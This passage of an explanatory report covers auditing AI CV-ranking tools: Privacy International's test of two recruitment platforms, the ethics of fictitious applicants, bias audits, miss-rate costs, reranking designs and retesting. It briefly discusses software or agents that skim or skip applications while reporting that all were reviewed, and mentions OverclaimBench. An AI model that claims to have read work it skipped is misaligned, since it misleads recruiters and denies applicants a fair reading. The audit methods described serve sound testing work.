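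An outsider can avoid many of these problems by signing up as an employer. The campaign group Privacy International did this in early 2026 with two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and published the results in July as *Humanless Resources?* (2026).

Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes this set-up. The group opened free trial accounts and posted ten identical adverts for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, based on its own past vacancies. Two staff members wrote their own true CVs and sent one copy to each advert for their role, then sent all ten copies to a single advert. They also applied with CVs that ChatGPT had written from a list of their previous jobs and the full text of the advert. The test deceived no other employer, and no real applicants were competing for the jobs.

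Identical CVs got different scores. On Talenteria, the ten copies of the legal officer's CV scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's scored between 1.9 and 3.3. Scores on Talenteria also varied when all ten copies went to the same advert. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologist copies a match of 28%.

The ChatGPT CVs did better than the human-written ones, even though they lacked information that any employer would look for. The technologist's CV had a bracketed placeholder, "Degree, subject, institution – if applicable", where the degree should have been. Talenteria still scored copies of this CV between 4.4 and 4.57, higher than any copy of the human-written version. Manatal gave identical copies of it 55% and 78%. The legal officer's ChatGPT CV, which also contained placeholders, outscored the human-written version on both platforms.

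Privacy International suggests that the platforms may have been matching keywords. Talenteria (2026) replied that it doesn't favour machine-written CVs as such, but that a CV tailored to an advert can seem a better match because it contains more of the same terms. It also said its AI "always processes the full CV text". Manatal didn't respond.

A language model can read the same CV twice and score it differently, as a person might, so the varying scores are not evidence that the software skipped text. The variation could still decide the outcome. With a pass mark of 6, a copy that scored 5.5 would fail and one that scored 7.23 would pass.

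The high scores for CVs with placeholders are more suggestive but still inconclusive, because the software may have missed the empty education section or read it and given it little weight. The human and ChatGPT CVs also differed in wording, detail and overlap with the advert, so the missing degree wasn't the only thing that could have affected the scores. A better test would score two copies of one CV, differing only in the education line, ten times each. If the scores didn't differ, that line probably had no effect, but Talenteria's statement about processing the full text could still be true.

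No advert had more than a handful of distinct CVs, so the test also doesn't show what either platform would do with 200 different applicants. The results may be out of date, because Talenteria said it had used OpenAI's GPT-4-generation models at the time and had since moved to the GPT-5 family. It also said it released a new version of the product about once a month.

In the trial, Privacy International told Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6 and to move higher scorers forward. The platform failed to put three of the ten legal officers in any category, including one who scored 7. At a real company, such applicants might hear nothing and conclude that nobody had read their CV, although the software had scored it.

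### Deception, displaced applicants and fake-applicant filters

Sending invented applicants to real employers raises ethical problems that a trial account largely avoids. The employer hasn't agreed to take part and doesn't know that the applicant is fictitious. Zschirnt (2016), in *Revisiting Ethics in Correspondence Testing*, accepts that this breaks the usual rules on informed consent and voluntary participation. She argues that breaking them can be justified in studies of discrimination, because employers who knew about the test would behave differently, and concludes that careful correspondence tests are ethical.

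That defence is weaker for an audit of software. The ethics codes of several professional associations allow research without consent only when it can't be done without deception, according to Times Higher Education's *Sending politicians fake emails is sometimes necessary*. The owner's consent doesn't make a ranker process applications more thoroughly, so the auditor should first ask the employer or try a trial account. Deception is easier to defend if employers refuse, or if the question is how real companies set up their software.

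A recruiter usually loses little time to one fictitious application. Bertrand and Mullainathan argue that four résumés hardly change a pool of several hundred. But a strong planted candidate takes one of the few places on the shortlist. In the payroll example, the auditor received 72 invitations, and each may have deprived a real applicant of an interview.

Withdrawing promptly limits this harm. Bartoš and colleagues sent only one email to each employer and declined every interview within two days. An auditor could decline on the same day, though even that is too late if the employer has already rejected the person in eleventh place. The auditor should also ask the employer to delete the application, because the invented person could otherwise be recommended for a later job. Manatal, for instance, recommends candidates from the whole pool of applicants on an account.

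The law varies by country, and Zschirnt advises researchers to settle the legal and ethical position separately in each one. Kline and colleagues note that it remains unresolved in the United States whether organisations that test employers this way have legal standing. A job site's terms may also forbid false identities or automated applications. Some companies dropped out of the later rounds of Kline and colleagues' study because their job portals had added technical barriers.

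Employers are also looking harder for fakes. TechCentral.ie's *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* reports on a survey of 500 people in the UK and Ireland for Greenhouse's 2026 employer report. Of the employers, 90% had changed their hiring process because of fake or AI-generated applications, and 89% believed they had turned away real people whose applications seemed fake. Greenhouse sells AI interviews as a remedy, so it has an interest in these findings. But if they are even roughly right, employers will reject many fictitious applicants as fake. This would lower the reply rates for both versions and shrink the difference between them, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that employers weren't reading the applications. More fake applications could also make employers more suspicious of real ones.

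Real applicants can also seek evidence under EU and UK data-protection law, which lets them request their personal data and meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Privacy International doubts that employers could always give a full explanation. Still, if the records contained a score for every stage except the CV, the applicant would have reason to ask whether the ranker had ever processed it.

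### Testing with the employer's consent

Consent works less well when people read the applications. In *Incentivized Resume Rating*, Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) asked employers to rate résumés they knew were hypothetical. This method can reveal which qualifications employers value without deceiving them, but not how many applications they would ordinarily skip, because people who have agreed to rate résumés will probably read them.

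When the ranker is software, the employer can know about the test while the ranker receives only the usual files and prompt. The auditor can then use applications from an old vacancy, so that no real applicant loses a place, move the plant to different positions in the list, run the controls and compare the results with any logs. If the audit also covers recruiters, a senior manager can consent without telling them the dates, and someone else can remove the plants before invitations go out.

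| | Live vacancies | Trial account | Employer's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor sees | Replies | Scores and rankings | Scores, shortlists and any logs |
| Control over the plant's place | Only the date of applying | Usually yes | Yes |
| Settings tested | The employer's | The auditor's | The employer's |
| Risk to real applicants | Lost interviews | None | None with an old vacancy |

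Asking for the employer's consent gives it some control over the result. It might agree to test only its best-run vacancy, change the settings beforehand or refuse to publish a bad score. The auditor can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on the vacancies, the number of runs and the publication of the results. The auditor could then send a few applications to live vacancies to check whether the employer's everyday system behaves like the one it offered for testing, though so few would reveal only a large difference.

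### What New York's bias audits check

If the law already required employers to test whether their rankers read every application, outsiders would have less need to do so. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, but its rules, adopted in 2023, don't require a test of reading. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor must calculate the share selected from each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and from their combinations, then compare the groups:

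$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

A ranker can do well on this measure without reading any applications. If it drew ten names at random from each pool, it would select all groups at about the same rate over many vacancies, and the impact ratios would be close to 1. A ranker that read only the first 120 of 200 applications would do equally well if no group tended to apply later than another.

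If one group applies later than another, leaving applications unread can make a ranker's results look biased. Suppose two groups each send 100 applications, and the first 120 to arrive include 75 from one group and 45 from the other. If the ranker reads only those 120 and selects ten without favouring either group, it will select, on average, 6.25 people from the first group and 3.75 from the second. The impact ratio is 0.6, below the four-fifths (0.8) that US regulators commonly use as a warning sign. The audit would detect the unequal result but not its cause, so an employer might look for prejudice in the model's judgement when the disparity came from the unread applications.

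Averages can also hide problems at individual positions. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one company's tool. The combined figures hid the fact that 26% of Black applicants had applied for positions where the tool discriminated against their group by the four-fifths rule. Checking each position separately would expose such gaps between groups, but it would not expose a ranker that leaves the same share of every group unread.

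## Deciding whether a miss rate is acceptable and what to change

Suppose an audit finds that a ranker inspects 80% of applications. The employer may reply that this is enough, because a ranker can find ten good people without reading every application.

For some applications, it is plainly right for a ranker to skip candidates. A hospital can't employ a pharmacist without a registration, so a filter that drops 60 unregistered applicants deprives none of them of a job they could have had. The dispute is about candidates that the ranker skips merely because they look unlikely.

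Search experiments partly support this kind of skipping. In *Deal With It*, Clavié, Shandilya and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rerank keyword-search results from ten collections. Reading only the top 20 results raised the average nDCG@10 from 44.7 to 53.8 out of 100, and reading all 100 raised it to 57.6. Reading a fifth of the results gave about 70% of the improvement, and on two collections it scored higher than reading all 100. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) reports that giving the model results 31 to 100 added more noise than useful information. The LongRanker model of Zhou and colleagues scored 73.63 with 100 documents and 71.05 with 200.

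Some rankers never compare the full texts. *LRanker* (Feng, Lei and colleagues, 2026) ranks pools of up to 6.8 million products this way. Before any query arrives, its model turns each item's text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Software groups similar embeddings and averages each group. The model receives these averages with the query, as a summary of the pool, and produces an embedding for the query. The items whose embeddings match it best rank highest. On the largest pool, LRanker beat earlier recommendation systems by 20% to 30%.

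That design is sensible for a shop, where missing the best of 6.8 million garments makes almost no difference to the customer, but it would be a poor one for job applications. In a test with 3,884 films, LRanker had the best score of all the systems, yet its nDCG@10 was only 8.0 out of 100. Each user had one correct film, which would score 29 points even in tenth place, so the correct film reached the top ten for at most 28% of users.

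An auditor can measure whether a filter is sound. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a first search keeping 50 passages per question retained 97.9% of the relevant passages for one set of encyclopedia questions but only 63.9% for questions about detective stories. Reading the kept passages carefully could not recover the other 36%. An employer who relies on a filter should therefore run strong planted candidates through it and count how many pass.

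### When an employer owes everyone a reading

Efficiency does not justify skipping applications if somebody has promised that all of them will be read. If the hospital advertises that it considers every application, or the software reports that it has reviewed all 200, even one unread application makes the statement false, however good the shortlist is. A recruiter who believes the statement also has no reason to open the other 190 files.

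An employer can sometimes fix this by changing the statement to "The system read 120 of the 200 applications," so the recruiter can decide whether to read the other 80. If the system can read only 120, the employer can also choose them at random, which gives every application a 60% chance of being read instead of always leaving out the people who applied last.

Other tasks require reading every item. An agent that checks a payments service for security faults can't skip files that look unpromising, because one fault in an unopened file may expose every customer.

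### The price of a lost candidate

Where nobody has promised a full reading, the employer can compare the cost of more reading with the cost of losing a candidate. More reading pays for itself once the miss rate exceeds

$$m^* = \frac{C}{n\,L}$$

where *C* is the cost of the extra reading, *n* is the number of candidates in the pool whose loss would matter, and *L* is the cost of losing one of them. The formula assumes that the extra reading would catch every miss.

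Suppose the hospital expects one applicant who can run the sterile-medicines unit, and would have to recruit again if the ranker missed that person. Du and Liu cite an average cost of more than $4,700 per hire. Paying a pharmacist $40 an hour to spend two minutes on each of the 190 rejected applications would cost about $253. The tolerable miss rate is therefore 253/4,700, or 5.4%. A ranker that misses 23% of strong plants causes an expected loss of $1,081, four times the cost of reading the rejected applications. If the ranker had missed no strong plants in 60 runs, the highest plausible miss rate would be 4.9%, so the hospital could reasonably leave those applications unread.

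The tolerable miss rate depends heavily on the price of the remedy. If a software change costs an extra dollar per vacancy, the tolerable rate falls to 0.02%, far below what an audit could measure. The hospital should make that change without calculating a tolerable rate, and do the calculation only for remedies that use people's time.

The formula also counts only the employer's losses. With 12 strong applicants for one post, the hospital barely suffers if two go unread, because ten remain, but each of those two has lost a fair chance at the job. An employer who thinks this matters should set *L* higher than its own losses.

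### Matching the remedy to the misses

More reading helps only if a lack of reading caused the misses. The position curve, the control runs and the paired defective plants usually narrow down the cause.

| Pattern of misses | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all beyond a certain place | A length limit, an upload limit or an early stop | Send smaller groups and count the files that arrive |
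| More common towards one end or in the middle | Order effects | Compare candidates in groups, or combine several shuffled runs |
| Scattered, and just as common in small pools | Careless judging | A better model or clearer criteria |
| Scattered, but rare in small pools | Files skipped at random, or a crowded prompt | One call per application |
| Defective plants shortlisted at every place, but rejected when read alone | Skimming | Ask for the decisive facts before the verdict |
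| Plants lost before they reach the model | The filter | Loosen or remove it |

If the hospital's ranker often shortlists the pharmacist whose registration has ended, the prompt can require it to give the registration line from each application before ranking anyone, and software can check each line against the file. If an agent skims, another option is to divide the files among subagents, which raised the share of lines read in OverclaimBench.

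Order effects sometimes have a remedy that takes less work. *Learning from Emptiness* (2026) describes giving the model a list of empty passages to measure which positions in the list it prefers, then correcting its real rankings for that preference. This can remove a preference for early applications, but it can't help with an application that the model never received.

### The cost of reading 200 applications

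The table compares ways to rank the hospital's pool. It assumes 900 tokens per application, 352 for the advert (the average job posting in Du and Liu's data) and $5 per million input tokens. Output costs extra, particularly if the model reasons at length.

| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 in one prompt | 1 | 180,000 | $0.90 |
| Ten groups of 20, then a final of 40 | 11 | 220,000 | $1.10 |
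| 200 separate scores | 200 | 250,000 | $1.25 |
| Overlapping windows of 20, step of 10 | 19 | 349,000 | $1.74 |
| Ten best, picked one at a time from the whole pool | 10 | 1.8 million | $8.82 |
| Best and worst of the pool, removed until none remain | 100 | 9.1 million | $46 |
| Every pair | 19,900 | 42.8 million | $214 |

Bito and colleagues found that picking one candidate at a time was the most consistent of the remedies they compared. Li and colleagues remove the best and worst candidates together. Comparing candidates in pairs takes fewer calls if the employer wants only a shortlist. *LLM Optimization Unlocks Real-Time Pairwise Reranking* (2025) uses a single pass of comparisons to bring the best candidate to the top. For 200 candidates, one pass takes 199 calls, and repeating it to fill ten places takes 1,945 in total.

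Most of these sums are trivial compared with the cost of a hire, so the hospital can choose a method based on how it treats a strong applicant.

Sliding windows are more likely to miss strong applicants near the end of the list. One pass over *N* candidates with windows of *w* and a step of *s* takes (*N* − *w*)/*s* + 1 windows, or 19 for the hospital's pool. If each window independently has a 98% chance of ranking a strong applicant correctly, that applicant's chance of reaching the top ten falls from 98% at the front of the list to 68% at the end, and averages 82% over all 200 places. Giving the last applicant a 95% chance would require each window to be correct 99.7% of the time.

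A ranker can also put the same two documents in opposite orders in neighbouring windows. When GPT-3.5 ranked 100 documents, Zhou and colleagues counted an average of 67 such pairs per query. Neighbouring windows share 360 pairs in this set-up, so about 19% were reversed. A newer model would probably do better.

The hospital could reduce the number of calls each applicant has to get through by splitting the pool into ten groups of 20, keeping the best four from each and comparing those 40 in a final call. Applicants would then have to succeed only twice, wherever they started in the pool. With a 98% chance each time, their chance of succeeding both times is 96%.

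Ranking applications in groups can lose strong applicants because only a fixed number, the *quota*, advances from each group. If seven of the ten best applicants land in one group and four advance, a perfect ranker reads all seven and still drops three. When applications are in random order, a perfect ranker loses an average of 0.77 applicants from the top ten with a quota of two, about 0.01 with a quota of four, and none with a quota of ten.

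The loss is much larger if a filter has already sorted the list and the software cuts it into consecutive blocks, because the first block then holds most of the best candidates. Clavié and colleagues recommend dealing the candidates out in turn instead, so that the first goes to group one, the second to group two, and so on. With five groups of 20 and a quota of four, an average of 2.0 of the top ten candidates exceed their group's quota when the groups are consecutive blocks, compared with about 0.1 when they are dealt. Dealing also raised nDCG@10 from 54.9 to 57.6, which is within the margin of error of the sliding window's 57.9, and took six calls instead of nine.

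Another way to avoid the quota is to advance everyone who beats a fixed standard. *Generate to Accelerate* (2026) does this in a sliding window by adding a machine-written document to each window and promoting every document that ranks above it. An employer could use an invented application that only just deserves an interview as the standard.

### Ranking the list again

If one pass leaves good candidates too low in the ranking, a second might move them up. Czinczoll, Liu and Betello, in *Iterative Reranking as a Compute-Scaling Method for LLM-based Rankers*, ran five passes of sliding windows, using the ranking from each pass as the starting order for the next.

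In the hospital's case, an applicant who starts last and drops out in the twelfth window would begin the second pass needing 9 successes instead of 19. Under the same 98% assumption, two passes raise the last applicant's chance of ending in the top ten from 68% to 92%. The 92% figure holds only if failures are independent, because a model that misjudges an application for the same reason every time will drop it again.

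Repeated passes have had mixed results. On a standard set of search passages, five passes raised Qwen3-8B's nDCG@40 from 52.1 to 56.4. On 1,000 mostly difficult shopping queries, the same model's nDCG@5 fell from 82.1 to 79.9 and Gemma3-4B's fell from 76.6 to 73.8. RankZephyr, a model trained for ranking, gained less than a point. Five passes over 200 applications would take 95 windows and 1.7 million tokens. Even two passes would use about three times as many tokens as two rounds of groups, and under the 98% assumption the last applicant's chance would be lower, at 92% rather than 96%.

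### Stopping candidates from affecting each other

When a language model reads a long prompt, it normally processes each résumé in light of those before it, so the order can change how it represents each one. *Independent encoding* prevents this by having the model process each candidate as if they came directly after the job advert, even though it still receives the whole list at once.

Du and Liu built a résumé ranker that does this almost completely. The first ten tokens of each résumé can still interact with the rest of the prompt, so the model can make some comparisons. Their 15-place test measured accuracy by *mean reciprocal rank*, which averages scores of 1 when the correct résumé is ranked first, 1/2 when it is second, 1/3 when it is third and so on. Accuracy varied by 0.208 between the best and worst places with ordinary training, but by only 0.014 with their design, which also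 had higher average accuracy.

Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, cut all connections between candidates. On lists of 25 films, the agreement between rankings from different starting orders rose from 0.886 to 0.988, where 1 means identical. Ranking quality, measured by nDCG@10, fell slightly from 0.849 to 0.817. They acknowledge that isolating the candidates may discard useful comparisons.

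Both methods require changes inside the model, so an employer who rents a model through a vendor can't apply them. The nearest substitute is to score each application in its own call.

### What separate scores guarantee

If ordinary software, rather than an agent, sends 200 calls with one application in each, the model receives each application with the advert. The software can also check that 200 real scores came back, with no default values filling gaps. Scoring ten documents per call, as *ReBOL* (2026) does, would cut the hospital's 200 calls to 20 but weaken this arrangement, because each applicant would again share a prompt with nine others.

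Sending the model every application doesn't ensure that it judges each one well. Models in the earlier tests by Roy and colleagues overlooked missing qualifications even with one résumé in the prompt. Whether scoring résumés separately improves judgement seems to depend on the model. In Du and Liu's tests, a model with six billion parameters had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.50 when it scored résumés separately and 0.23 when it received 15 together. GLM-4, more than 16 times as large, did slightly better with the résumés together (0.78) than separately (0.75).

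The scores may not share a common scale either, because the model scores each applicant in a separate call, with nobody to compare them with. If 30 applicants get 4 out of 5, you can't tell from the scores which ten to interview, and the software may break the tie by upload order. Identical CVs also received scores from 5.5 to 7.23 in Privacy International's test.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models*, measured how much the scale matters. When their model scored passages in groups and they merged the scores into one ranking, the average nDCG@10 was only 52.1, because a high score in a weak group didn't mean the same as a high score in a strong one. Scoring each passage independently gave 55.3. Training the model to keep its group scores in line with its independent ones gave the best result, 56.8. Reversing or shuffling the input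 then changed the results by at most one point on the four collections they tested, and a sliding-window ranker took about 23 times as long.

An employer can get some of both benefits without training anything. The hospital could score all 200 applications separately, keep the top 40 and compare those in a single prompt, for about $1.43. The first stage only has to separate plausible applicants from implausible ones, so a point of noise in a score rarely matters. The second stage decides close cases by comparing applicants directly. The hospital could plant strong applications in the full pool to measure how often they miss the top 40.

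### Testing the repaired ranker

A repaired ranker should be tested again with new planted candidates. Suppose the hospital's software team looks at the five pharmacists planted in the first audit and adds a line to the prompt about clean-room work in earlier jobs. The ranker may now find all five but still miss a strong applicant whose decisive experience is of another kind.

To test whether a repair works beyond the plants the team has seen, the auditor can write 20 plants at the start, give the team ten and keep the other ten secret until the retest. The secret plants should differ from the rest in their decisive facts as well as their wording. If the repaired ranker shortlists 95% of the familiar plants and 75% of the secret ones, the team has largely taught it to find the familiar plants. Once the team has seen the secret plants, the auditor needs new ones for the next retest.

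The retest should use the same bands, number of runs and controls, because a new prompt can change how well the ranker judges applications as well as how many it reads. Suppose hits rise from 77 to 94 in 100 runs. The improvement is 17 points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 26 if the runs are independent. If sensitivity when read, measured in the small pools, also rose from 0.80 to 0.97, and the lucky-hit rate is 0.05, then the inspection rate was (0.77 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.96 before the change and (0.94 − 0.05)/(0.97 − 0.05) = 0.97 after, so the ranker judges applications better but reads about as many as before.

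A retest after changing the prompt has to include the defective plants as well as the strong ones. A prompt that tells the ranker to be generous to unusual careers may help it find strong applicants it had missed, but may also let through a pharmacist with no registration.

Vendors change their models often, so one retest isn't enough. At $5 per million tokens, the 100 main runs cost about $90 and a monthly check of 20 runs costs $18. Twenty runs can't measure a small change, but they would reveal the old fault if it returned, because a ranker that misses 23% of plants has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 20 independent runs without a miss.
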